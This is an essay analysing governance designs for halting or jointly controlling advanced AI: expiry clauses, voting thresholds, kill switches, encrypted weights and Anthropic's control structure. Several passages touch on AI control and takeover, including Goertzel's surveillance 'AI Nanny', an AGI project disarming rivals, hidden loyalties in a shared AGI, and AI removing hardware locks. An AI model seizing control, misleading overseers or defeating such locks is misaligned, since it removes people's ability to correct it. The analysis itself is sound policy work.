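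Amodei's motives are a separate matter. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that an unregulated race is likely to end in disaster, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Amodei now wants binding law, which partly answers the question, though companies would greatly influence how regulators interpreted that law.

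A company that profits from a restriction will find new arguments for keeping it. That is a reason to expect the restriction to outlast its purpose, though it does not show that the restriction is bad. The MIRI draft would hurt today's AI companies, so they are less likely to defend it for profit. Its most likely defenders would be the two governments on the Executive Council, because each would hold a veto over the most important technology in the world and would lose that veto when the treaty ended.

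### Whether monitoring would lead to tyranny

Scher and colleagues accept that their plan creates some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, since it gathers AI chips into a few places, monitors training and tracks researchers. Their main reply is that the present course is much worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, and they could make their rule permanent. The treaty would prevent this while it lasted and give the world time to develop institutions able to handle such power.

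They add that governments already inspect nuclear facilities, control exports of sensitive technology and restrict the publication of nuclear research. They suggest limiting the new powers by defining them narrowly, sharing control among several countries and making the system transparent.

The main reply, which compares the treaty with no treaty, omits what happens after the treaty ends. Let p be the chance that somebody seizes permanent power if the race continues, q the chance that the treaty becomes a permanent tyranny, and s the chance that somebody seizes permanent power after the restrictions end. The treaty reduces the risk of permanent tyranny only if q + (1 − q)s is less than p. Suppose p is 20% and q is 5%. If the world uses the time well enough to bring s down to 10%, the total is 14.5%, which is lower than the risk without a treaty. But if the time is wasted and s stays at 20%,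 the total is 24%, and the treaty has made tyranny more likely, though it may still have prevented extinction.

The reply therefore depends on how the halt is used. MIRI's suggested exit conditions are promising because leaders could insist on a solution to the concentration of power before lifting any restrictions. But MIRI also expects the halt to end with one globally monitored AI project, and whoever controlled that project might have more power than any company has today.

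Monitoring AI is less like existing surveillance than it seems. AI depends on computers and ideas, which are far more widespread than the materials nuclear inspectors track. Citizens can also sometimes escape an abusive government by moving to a rival country, and journalists there can expose what that government does. If every major power enforced a treaty together, there would be fewer such countries.

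The rivalry between the United States and China, the two main enforcers, would offer some protection. Neither would let the other use the inspectorate to dominate it, and each would run its own checks on the coalition's information. Either could even veto a surprise inspection of its own territory. But the rivalry would mostly protect the two governments from each other. A government could still use the treaty's list of AI researchers to harass the dissidents among them, and the other government might see no reason to object.

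The draft treaty gives strong protection to people who report secret chips or banned research. It forbids anyone to punish them, cancels any contract that would silence them and offers their families asylum. The protection covers reports of treaty violations and threats of human extinction, but the draft does not list using the monitoring system to spy on political opponents as a violation. An inspector who revealed that a government was doing this would therefore not clearly qualify. Negotiators could extend the same protection to people who expose abuses of the system without making the ban any easier to evade.

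## Arrangements that expire on a fixed date

An *expiry clause* ends an arrangement on a set date unless people renew it. It depends mainly on the calendar, whereas an exit condition needs someone to judge whether it has been met, and judges can disagree for decades. Under MIRI's treaty of unlimited duration, people who want the restrictions to end have to persuade others, but an expiry clause shifts that burden to people who want them to continue, each time the date comes round.

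The founders usually choose the date at the start, when the least is known about how long the danger will last. They also decide who can renew the arrangement, and what happens if the date arrives without a decision. This default gives power to anyone who prefers it, because they can get it by blocking every alternative.

The length of the term involves a trade-off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an arrangement lasts a century only if its members renew it at the end of every term. While the danger lasts, each renewal has a 5% chance of failing, perhaps because of an unrelated quarrel. Once the danger has passed, the members still renew 90% of the time, out of habit or self-interest.

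| Length of each term | Renewals needed to last a century | Chance of losing an arrangement people still need | Chance of keeping one nobody needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 19 | 62% | 14% |
| 10 years | 9 | 37% | 39% |
| 25 years | 3 | 14% | 73% |
| 50 years | 1 | 5% | 90% |

No term in the table keeps both errors below one in three. An expiry date forces people to consider whether the danger remains, but it doesn't help them find out. To bring both errors below one in three, the founders would have to make renewal more likely when the danger is real and less likely when it is not, which requires someone who can tell the difference.

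### An AI guardian with a 200-year term

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a system that would protect humanity while people worked out how to create superintelligence safely. He imagined an AI somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps by as much as people exceed apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence. The goals would include:

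- handing control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- preventing any technology that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals;
- helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity;
- avoiding actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance;
- staying open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it has misread its goals.

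Goertzel included a time limit because he thinks a permanent or very long restraint on new technology is undesirable. He admits that the 200-year limit is somewhat arbitrary.

Althaus (2011), in *LINK*, quoted the proposal on the forum LessWrong, where readers noticed a conflict between the first two goals. The commenter jimrandomh pointed out that a more intelligent AI would be a threatening technology, and that preparing it to take over would require research and prototypes, which the Nanny would have to suppress. Carl Shulman replied that the ban should probably cover only unauthorized or unsupervised work.

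Shulman's reading removes the contradiction, but it puts the Nanny in charge of approving work on its own replacement. Researchers would learn most from prototypes nearly as capable as the final system, but the Nanny has most reason to forbid those. Forbidding them would leave the successor untested at the deadline, while allowing them would expose the world for years to a danger that the Nanny is supposed to prevent. The Nanny could instead design the successor itself, but it would then be choosing the world's next ruler.

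The deadline would not return power to people either, because a stronger AI takes over when the Nanny's term ends. None of the listed goals sets an end date for that stronger AI.

If the 200-year deadline arrived without a solution, Goertzel suggests launching the Nanny again for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for handing over control. But by then the original Nanny would have to cede control, and only to a more intelligent AI. Relaunching the Nanny would require someone to override that instruction, and anyone able to do that in year 200 could probably have done it in year 20.

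Goertzel accepts that if people solved the problem after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180. He recommends patience, since the Nanny would keep everyone alive and fairly happy. This reply is odd, because a mandate to hand over *within* 200 years seems to allow an early handover. But somebody would then have to decide whether the successor was ready, which would bring back all the difficulties of exit conditions.

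Goertzel's entire response to the possibility that somebody notices a fatal flaw soon after the launch is "Oops". The Nanny's openness to suggestions might help if it had misinterpreted its goals, but not if the goals themselves were bad. The commenter jimrandomh also saw this openness as a security hole, a problem that any correctable enforcer AI would share. He liked the idea of temporarily capping an AI system's intelligence, but only for a much shorter period, as a step in developing and testing it.

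### An interim treaty for building AGI

MacAskill has drafted a treaty with a much earlier deadline. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he proposes that the United States and eight allies build AGI together and agree not to train the largest models outside the project. He calls the draft a work in progress and expects to be wrong about many of the specifics.

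The treaty would be temporary. Its members would have to make "definitive arrangements" within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why. If AI improves fast enough, the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone planning it. Designing a good world government is very hard, and people would probably do it better later, after more thought and with help from advanced AI.

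If AGI arrived in 2030, the interim terms would have to end by 2035. If it arrived in 2043, the members would have only two years to choose permanent terms, and if it had not arrived by 2045, they would have to choose them before anyone knew what AGI could do.

The fixed year is useful because members might disagree about when AGI had arrived. The draft defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can, and leaves disputes to an expert committee. A government that liked the interim terms could keep arguing that AGI had not arrived because people still did some job better. The 2045 limit would eventually end the interim period, but in the first example this tactic could still stretch it from five years to fifteen.

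A more serious gap is that the draft requires definitive arrangements but doesn't specify what happens if the members fail to agree on any. Amendments need two-thirds of the votes, and the United States would hold 52%, so it could at least block any replacement made by amendment.

### How Intelsat's interim terms ended

MacAskill took the idea of an interim treaty from Intelsat, which the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to run a global communications satellite system. As Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts, the United States got a quick agreement and about 60% of the votes in return for promising to negotiate permanent terms later.

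The timetable is in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). The United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) gives the date the permanent terms took effect.

| Step | Date set in 1964 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Report on permanent terms | By 1 January 1969 | December 1968 |
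| Conference opens | Within three months of the report | 24 February 1969 |
| Delegates agree on a text | None | May 1971 |
| Permanent terms take effect | 1 January 1970, as a target | 12 February 1973 |

The members missed their target by three years and six weeks. Abbott Washburn, who led the American delegation for most of the talks, recalled in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985) that the delegation's first leader had expected to finish in a single meeting. Agreement took 27 months. Delegates spent weeks arguing about whether countries could set up separate regional systems, and they also argued about how soon Intelsat would take over its own management from Comsat, the American company that ran the satellites.

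The new terms capped each member's share of the votes at 40%, ended Comsat's control of the management after a transition that lasted until 1979, and made regional systems possible.

The deadline had little to do with this. The 1964 agreement required members only to try to have new terms in place by 1970, and it kept the old terms in force until they succeeded. New terms also needed approval from two-thirds of the members, who together had to hold two-thirds of the investment quotas. Since the American quota could never fall below 50.5%, the United States could have withheld its approval and kept its majority for as long as the other members stayed.

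The United States gave way for other reasons. A global telephone system was worth little without other countries' ground stations, and any member could leave on three months' notice. The United States also wanted to impress developing countries with its generosity, which would have been difficult if it had broken a promise to share control. Membership grew from 69 countries to 79 during the talks. Washburn thought Comsat's managers had recognized that the organization had to evolve.

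American officials had also expected their advantage to shrink. In the US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation*, they wrote that their bargaining power might be "at its peak during the early years of the system", while they had a monopoly on rockets. So it made sense for them to give up control in the 1970s in exchange for control in the 1960s.

With AGI, the advantage might grow instead. Forethought concedes that the United States may be less willing to make such a trade if its dominance is increasing. If automated research produces about five years of progress in one, as MacAskill's colleagues guess, most of the shift in power could happen before the first formal meeting on permanent terms. By then the leading country might no longer need its allies' chips or researchers. A three-year delay like Intelsat's would also matter much more.

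MacAskill's draft would give every founding member access to switches that can shut down the project's data centres, to preserve the allies' bargaining power. That could give the deadline the force that Intelsat's lacked, as long as the switches still worked after five years of AGI redesigning computers and their defences.

### Why temporary measures get renewed

Richard Kennaway, another commenter under the post by Althaus, compared the AI Nanny to British income tax. Parliament introduced the present tax in 1842 as a temporary measure. It expires every year, and Parliament renews it each time. Kennaway meant this as a warning about emergency measures, but the example also shows a benefit of expiry clauses, because the government has to ask Parliament for the money again every year.

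A fixed expiry date is less useful if the people who hold a power can also renew it. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president extends it. President Carter declared one in November 1979, during the hostage crisis in Iran, and his successors were still renewing it more than four decades later.

Renewal by a legislature is a somewhat better check. In the Patriot Act of 2001, Congress set 16 new surveillance powers to expire on 31 December 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It kept extending the other two, one of which allowed investigators to demand business records, until both lapsed in March 2020 because Congress and the president had not agreed on another extension. Sixteen powers in one country are a small sample, and an expiry clause may also help a doubtful power to pass. Still, the two that lapsed would have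 been less likely to end if ending them had required a new law.

International deadlines depend more on what the strongest states want. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years. It provided for a conference at the end of that time to decide, by a majority of all the parties, whether to continue the treaty "indefinitely" or extend it for one or more fixed periods, with no option to end it.

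According to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995), 111 of the 175 states attending sponsored Canada's proposal for an indefinite extension. Indonesia and 13 others proposed an alternative, which Malaysia's delegate described as a rolling series of 25-year periods. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, reports that before the conference, the two most likely outcomes seemed to be an indefinite extension by majority vote or rolling periods by consensus.

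On 11 May 1995, the president of the conference on extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty announced that a majority clearly favored making it permanent and that no vote was needed. The decision (United Nations, 1995) makes the treaty permanent "as a majority exists" for doing so. Malaysia's delegate objected that there was no consensus and that a secret ballot would have produced a different result. He argued that renewing the treaty for successive fixed periods would in effect have continued it indefinitely, while preserving a legal basis for judging whether the nuclear powers were keeping their promise to disarm.

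In return, the doubters got a package that included stronger review conferences every five years, a programme for disarmament, and a resolution on the Middle East (Kimball and Rydell, 2020, *The NPT in 1995*). A Canadian ambassador called the aim "permanence with accountability".

The permanence has held up better than the accountability. Negotiators finished a nuclear test ban treaty in 1996, as the package required, but it has never entered into force. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, reports that the 2026 conference ended in deadlock over Iran, and that the 2015 and 2022 conferences had also deadlocked over a single regional issue. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, observes that six months later the parties were still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses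 of nuclear energy.

In 1995, states without nuclear weapons had their only chance to bargain over whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would continue. They gave up that leverage by agreeing to make the treaty permanent in exchange for promises. Permanence may still have been the right choice for the world's safety, because a vote every 25 years on whether to keep the treaty could have ended it.

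A duty only to review an arrangement is weaker still. Article 109 of the UN Charter required the General Assembly, at its tenth annual session, to consider holding a conference to review the Charter if none had met by then. In 1955 the Assembly decided that a conference should take place "at an appropriate time" and appointed a committee to consider when. The conference has never met. The Charter stayed in force, so the five permanent members of the Security Council, who could veto any amendment anyway, lost nothing by the delay.

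### Preparing to race on the day

A deadline can also fail because people expect it to be kept. Suppose a ban on building superintelligence will end on 1 January 2045. A country that has stockpiled chips, built power stations and trained engineers by then will start with a lead. Every government has to suspect that others are preparing, so they all prepare. Some may start building in the last few months of the ban, because they would face little punishment under a treaty that is about to end.

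Game theorists have a stricter version of this argument. If nobody can punish cheating in the treaty's final year, every government will expect the others to cheat then, whatever happens before. Behaving well in the previous year then earns no reward, so governments cheat in that year too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Real governments don't reason so far ahead, and they may care about their reputations after the treaty ends. But the temptation to cheat still grows as the end date approaches, and it would be unusually strong if a lead of a few months in AI could be decisive.

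Members have less reason to prepare for a treaty's expiry if they expect to renew it. As renewal becomes more routine, the danger of a race falls, but the danger that the treaty never ends grows. A deadline that everyone took seriously would make the treaty more likely to end, but would also increase the danger of a race.

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six major powers shows how an end date can cause trouble years before it arrives. The cap on centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) was due to loosen after ten years, and the caps on enrichment and stockpiles after fifteen. President Obama acknowledged that in the deal's last few years Iran might need almost no time to produce enough material for a bomb. President Trump cited the end dates as one reason for abandoning the deal in May 2018, when the main limits still had years to run. Iran began to exceed them in 2019.

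This is an imperfect test of expiry clauses, because the two governments were hostile for many other reasons and Iran might never have signed a deal without end dates. But opponents used the end dates as an argument against the deal before those dates arrived.

Governments also disagreed about which rules were in force after the deal's final expiry date, though they agreed on the date itself. Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, let the deal's participants restore earlier UN sanctions until 18 October 2025 by complaining that Iran had seriously broken its commitments. Britain, France and Germany used this power on 28 August, seven weeks before it was due to lapse, and declared the sanctions restored a month later. Iran, Russia and China rejected the move, and in October they treated the resolution as having expired on schedule.

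### Lapsing into freedom or into prohibition

The Iran deal contained two opposite defaults. If nobody acted, the limits on Iran's enrichment would end. But once a participant had complained, sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that decision.

Designers of an AI treaty have the same choice. These are the main defaults that MacAskill's draft could adopt if its members missed their deadline:

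| Default at the deadline | Who can gain by blocking agreement | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The interim terms continue, as Intelsat's did | The United States, which keeps its majority | The interim becomes permanent |
| The treaty lapses and anyone may train large models | Whoever is best prepared to race | A race between rivals that have studied AGI for years |
| The ban on outside projects continues, but the joint project loses its permission to build stronger systems | Anyone who prefers a standstill | One country holds up progress, or somebody defects in secret |

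The third default, a standstill, seems to protect best against both catastrophe and tyranny. The country that dominated the project could not gain new capabilities by stalling, so it would have a reason to accept fairer terms. The standstill should apply to stronger systems rather than to every existing one. After five years, hospitals and power grids might depend on AGI, and no government would believe a threat to switch it off.

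This default works only if somebody enforces the standstill after the deadline. If the strongest member already controls the data centres, it may simply carry on. One option MIRI's researchers list is chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences. These would enforce the standstill in hardware, but only until an AI system learned how to remove the lock.

The ban itself also never expires under this default, so the enforcers keep the powers needed to enforce it. Founders could limit the harm by making every other power lapse every few years unless people outside the enforcement body voted to renew it. These could include the authority to build stronger AI, keep surveillance records on ordinary people or settle political disputes. Goertzel's Nanny, for instance, could be limited to enforcing the ban from year 200 instead of handing the world to a stronger ruler. Lifting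 the ban would then take a deliberate decision, and the founders would have to settle who had the right to make it.

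## Deciding who can change or end the arrangement

A *key holder* is a state, body or person whose consent counts towards changing or ending an arrangement. Founders have to choose the key holders and decide how many must agree. If they require too few, a small group can take over the arrangement or end it while the danger remains, but if they require too many, one stubborn or corrupt key holder can keep it going forever.

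### When voting rules become a constitution

The founders of a joint AGI project might be deciding for the whole world who can change or end the arrangement. Forethought argues that such a project could turn into a world government, and its argument begins with alignment. Whoever builds AGI must decide what principles it will follow, and the obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the final say wherever those principles are unclear or need changing. The board would then control how the project's AGI systems behave, and how any later systems built by those AGIs behave.

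If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project might be able to automate 99% of the economy, raise an army, disarm every other power without bloodshed and stop rivals from settling space. It could still hand power back, for instance by publishing its models, but only if the board chose to. The board's voting rules would then function much like a constitution for the world.

The argument assumes that alignment works and that AI progress is fast, sustained and concentrated in one place. Forethought thinks nobody can rule out this scenario, but its conclusions about governance are tentative. MacAskill has since become more hesitant about an international project, partly because he now expects progress to accelerate less sharply.

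A project run by several governments would have better internal checks than a company, but fewer outside ones. A government can watch a company and seize it. Rival governments can threaten a single country that pulls ahead, perhaps by withholding the machines that make chips. Outsiders would have much less leverage over a coalition that included the whole chip supply chain, so restraining it would depend more on its own rules.

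### Who could block whom

Votes in MacAskill's proposed project follow shares. Besides the 52% for the United States, the other eight founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) get 15% between them. All countries in good standing share 10%, and later investors can buy the remaining 23%, though companies that buy shares get no votes. Forethought sets different rules for different powers:

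| Power | Who must agree | Could the United States block it alone? | Could the other founders block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine decisions | A majority of votes | Yes | No |
| Major decisions, including treaty amendments | Two-thirds of votes and six of the nine founders | Yes | Yes, if four of them refuse |
| Decrypting the AI model's weights (the numbers that make it work) | Six of the nine founders | No | Yes, if four of them refuse |
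| Shutting down the data centres | Apparently any founder, since all have access to kill switches | No | No |

The other members together would have at most 48% of the votes, too few to pass even a routine decision against the United States. Major decisions include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and what limits to place on its principles. Nobody could formally reverse one of these decisions without American consent. Enforcing the members' agreements is also a major decision, so the United States could veto enforcement against itself.

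The allies' protection is less secure than it looks in the table. The requirement for six founders appears in MacAskill's summary but not in the treaty text he drafted. Under that text, the United States would need only another 14.7% of the votes to pass a major decision, and it could get them from later investors. The draft also doesn't specify how to count shares that carry no votes. If companies bought the entire 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, which would be enough to amend the treaty by itself.

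The encrypted weights and kill switches are meant to stop the United States from taking over the data centres once AGI exists. One way to split a decryption key is Shamir's secret sharing. If any two holders should be able to recover the key, the key can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets one point on the line. Two holders can combine their points to find the line and therefore the key, but a single point fits every possible height. Requiring six holders works the same way, with a curve that takes six points to determine.

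This protects a stored model better than a running one, because computers have to decrypt the weights to use them. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, whose government might find a way to copy the weights after the founders had lawfully unlocked them. The kill switches would do little to stop a copy running elsewhere.

### Why the votes are weighted and fixed

MacAskill gives the United States a majority of votes because he thinks it would otherwise refuse to join, and because the most likely alternative is an American project with no foreign votes. Deciding routine matters by simple majority is also faster. He admits that his list of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but suspects that nothing fairer is feasible.

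Forethought also argues that leaving out most of the world matters less than it seems. A government that represents 100 million people represents 100 million times as many as a dictator does, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only another factor of about ten. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

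In the first argument, everyone whose government has a vote counts as equally represented. But if one country can block every change, citizens of the others have much less protection than the head count implies. A coalition in which nearly a third of the public would welcome a strong leader could also become authoritarian itself.

Fixed voting weights prevent a country from gaining votes by rapidly increasing its population, a problem that ordinary constitutions do not face. After AGI, a country might be able to create digital citizens, or raise children with artificial wombs and robots, as fast as it liked. If every person had one vote, a country with 5% of the world's people that doubled its population every year would have a majority within five years, provided the others stayed the same size. Giving each country one vote would avoid this, but Forethought estimates that around 100 small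 countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States.

Forethought concedes that if the weights are fixed, shares that begin in proportion to population could eventually become very disproportionate. MacAskill's shares would be disproportionate from the start. The United States has about 340 million people and the other eight founders have about 420 million between them, so an American would have more than four times the voting weight of a citizen of another founding country.

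The members could adjust the weights slowly, perhaps by no more than one percentage point a decade, so that no member could gain control through a sudden population boom. At that rate, the American veto would last nearly 190 years, since the United States could block any two-thirds decision until its share fell to a third. Even the 40% cap in Intelsat's permanent terms would have left the veto in place.

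### How many key holders an arrangement needs

A simple model shows why no voting rule protects perfectly against both takeover and deadlock. Suppose there are n key holders with one vote each, and at least k must agree before anything changes. Suppose also that f of them fail, each either because an attacker has captured it and votes in its name or because it refuses to approve a change that ought to happen.

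Suppose k of the n holders must agree to make a change, and f holders have been captured. The captured holders cannot act by themselves if k is greater than f, and the remaining n − f holders can still make a legitimate change if k is no greater than n − f. Both conditions hold only if k is between f + 1 and n − f, which is possible only if n is at least 2f + 1.

Three holders can therefore survive one failure of either kind, five can survive two, and nine can survive four. Two holders cannot survive any. The United States and China are in this position under the MIRI draft, which requires both to approve an amendment. Nine holders can survive four failures of either kind only if the rule requires exactly five votes. If it requires six, they can survive five captures but only three refusals.

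An example with nine equal holders illustrates the trade-off. Each holder has the same chance of being captured when somebody attempts a takeover, and the same chance of refusing when a legitimate change comes to a vote. The holders fail independently of one another.

| Votes required | Takeover succeeds, 10% risk per holder | Legitimate change fails, 10% risk | Takeover succeeds, 30% risk per holder | Legitimate change fails, 30% risk |
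|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 61% | Practically nil | 96% | 0.002% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 0.09% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.006% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 27% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.0003% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 54% |
| 9 of 9 | Practically nil | 61% | 0.002% | 96% |

Decrypting the weights requires six of the nine governments. This rule looks excellent if each government is 90% reliable, but if each is only 70% reliable, more than a quarter of legitimate changes fail.

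The top row applies to the kill switches if any founder can use them alone. With a 10% risk per holder, there is a 61% chance that at least one switch is in the wrong hands. A wrongful shutdown may do less harm than a stolen superintelligence, but it could still be a disaster if hospitals and power grids depended on the project. MacAskill mentions a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a share of the chips and can destroy only its own. This would limit the damage a captured government could do, but it would also prevent an honest government from stopping the whole project alone.

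The model also shows that an American veto would make legitimate changes much more likely to fail. If a change needs six founders, including the United States, and the risk per holder is 10%, the veto raises the chance that a legitimate change fails from 0.8% to more than 10%, while the chance of a successful takeover falls only from 0.006% to 0.004%. The United States may not join without a veto, but the veto adds almost no protection against outsiders, and none if the most likely usurper is the United States itself.

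### When key holders fail together

Nine governments, like nine copies of an AI system, are not independent if the same event can capture or frighten them all. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of failing in four decades out of five, and a 30% chance in the fifth, a decade of crisis. The average is still 10%, but under the six-of-nine rule the chance of a successful takeover rises to about 0.5%, 80 times the earlier figure, and the chance that a legitimate change fails rises from 0.8% to 5.5%.

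Most of the eight allies among MacAskill's founders depend on the United States for their defence, so an American government that wanted to unlock the weights could pressure all of them at once, and would need only five to give in. All nine governments would probably also take advice from the AGI they jointly owned, so a flaw or hidden loyalty in that system could mislead them all at the same time.

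Founders could look for key holders with different allies, political systems and suppliers of AI. An American president would find China harder to intimidate than Canada or the Netherlands. MacAskill would admit China only as a later investor, however, because he presumes that the United States would not accept it as a founder. A more varied group would be harder to take over, partly because its members would often struggle to agree, but that would also make deadlock more likely.

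Dividing control among more holders helps only if they are somewhat independent of each other. Ten ministries that answer to one president are effectively a single holder, while a court, an opposition party and a foreign rival might count as three, even if none of them is especially trustworthy.

### Choosing different thresholds for different decisions

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock studied a similar trade-off in ordinary politics in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They considered two kinds of cost to a member of a group. *External costs* come from decisions that other members make against that member's interests. These fall as more people must agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because anyone can then block a harmful proposal. *Decision-making costs* are the time and effort of reaching agreement. These rise as more people must agree, steeply near unanimity, because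 each of the last few holdouts can demand large concessions. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs, so a simple majority has no special status.

The same reasoning applies to choosing a threshold in the model of nine key holders. Raising the requirement from k votes to k + 1 prevents a takeover only when attackers have captured exactly k holders, and blocks an otherwise successful legitimate change only when exactly n − k of the n holders refuse. If each holder fails in either way with probability p, and takeover attempts and legitimate proposals are equally common, the increase is worthwhile when a takeover is more than ((1 − p)/p)^(2k − n) times as bad as a failed legitimate change.

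With a 10% risk per holder, six votes is the best rule if a takeover is between 9 and 729 times as bad as a failed change. Five votes is better below that range, and seven or more is better above it. With a 30% risk, six votes is best only if a takeover is between about 2 and 13 times as bad.

A failed attempt to change the arrangement does relatively little harm if the holders can try again next year. It is far more serious if the refusal lasts, because wrongly keeping a bad arrangement for centuries might be nearly as bad as a takeover. If the two were equally bad, five votes would be the best rule at either level of risk. High thresholds are therefore easiest to defend where deadlocks are temporary.

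This theory also has a problem in emergencies, when doing nothing may be the most dangerous choice. If six of nine governments must agree to halt a runaway AI project, four captured governments can keep it running. It may be better to let a few people stop a dangerous activity and require many to restart it.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes something similar for a project run by the US government alone. Either technical staff or leaders could trigger an emergency pause, while moving to the next stage would require a positive case that it was safe. Congress would give a board of technical experts binding authority to approve or reject steps such as training a new model. Because all these powers would come from one country's law, a later Congress could easily fix the board's flaws, or abolish it even if it worked well.

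An international project could let any of its nine founders order a pause that lapsed after 30 days unless six of them voted to extend it. A captured government could then delay work for a month but not shut it down permanently. If each founder could use this power only once a year, even nine hostile founders acting in turn could stop work for at most 270 days a year without extensions. But the rule would work only for activities that can safely be paused. If it applied to an inspectorate, anyone who captured one government could halt inspections for a month and use that time to build forbidden AI.

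### Control of Anthropic

Companies may face these questions before governments do. Forethought prefers governments partly because corporate governance was not designed or tested to control political power. Forethought fears that after AGI a chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it.

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 with a structure meant to limit investors' influence. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. The seven co-founders own a separate company that holds another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

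Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the special share that gives the founders their power disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes, so the founders lose their influence over that vote.

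Anyone who can see the membership list can check this condition by counting, which avoids the disputes about expert judgement that could prolong a treaty. But the number of remaining founders doesn't show whether the company is still dangerous or whether the founders still deserve their power, which three of them could keep for decades.

The trust's power has no expiry date, and its trustees choose their own successors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but that the trust will run the company once enough founders leave. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, this check on the trust applies to one "designated" director among the four it elects. If the trust appoints that director or removes them without cause, a board committee can refuse to approve the decision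 and put it to an employee vote.

Control will become slower to change after the founders' share ends. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats will be up for ordinary election each year. The filing also includes plans for the possible loss of the trust's stock, which are meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

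*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes an earlier version of the structure, in which a large enough majority of stockholders could remove the trust's power by amending it without the trustees' consent. The required majority would grow over time, to reflect experience and the need for firmer commitment as the technology became more powerful. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could still end the arrangement.

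A rising threshold protects the trust from investors who want to put profit before safety. It also makes bad trustees harder to remove as their decisions become more important. If this kind of supermajority power still exists and is decided by the general vote, the founders could block its use, because they now hold 50.1% of that vote.

Outsiders had trouble judging even the earlier rules because the trust agreement was not public, as loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* shortly before the filing. The company's charter let stockholders turn the trust's stock into ordinary shares only with the trust's consent, so any way to dismantle the trust had to be in the unpublished agreement. Key holders cannot deter abuse very well if the people they protect don't know what powers the key holders have.

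The power to elect directors also differs from the power to stop a dangerous model. Stokel-Walker (2026) finds in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that changing Anthropic's structure requires substantial agreement among several parties, but that the prospectus doesn't make clear who has the final say over releasing a model. OpenAI's rules are more explicit. Its agreement with California's attorney general lets the safety committee of its non-profit foundation halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

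Otherwise the decision belongs to OpenAI's chief executive or someone designated to act for him. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, though the committee's chair does not. There is also reason to doubt formal powers in general. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive. He returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

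### Locks that people can replace

States that share control of an AI system would probably encrypt its weights and sign their orders cryptographically. In 2026, AI helped weaken several cryptographic schemes within months. RSA, a common kind of encryption, is secure only as long as nobody can factor very large numbers. The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that engineers using AI coding agents reached 862 bits on 3 September and 896 bits on 19 September.

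Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a newer scheme that was a candidate US standard for digital signatures. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years, but a Claude model working with one researcher found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, before anyone had put it into use. If nine governments had built it into a treaty's equipment as a permanent lock, they would have needed a way to remove it.

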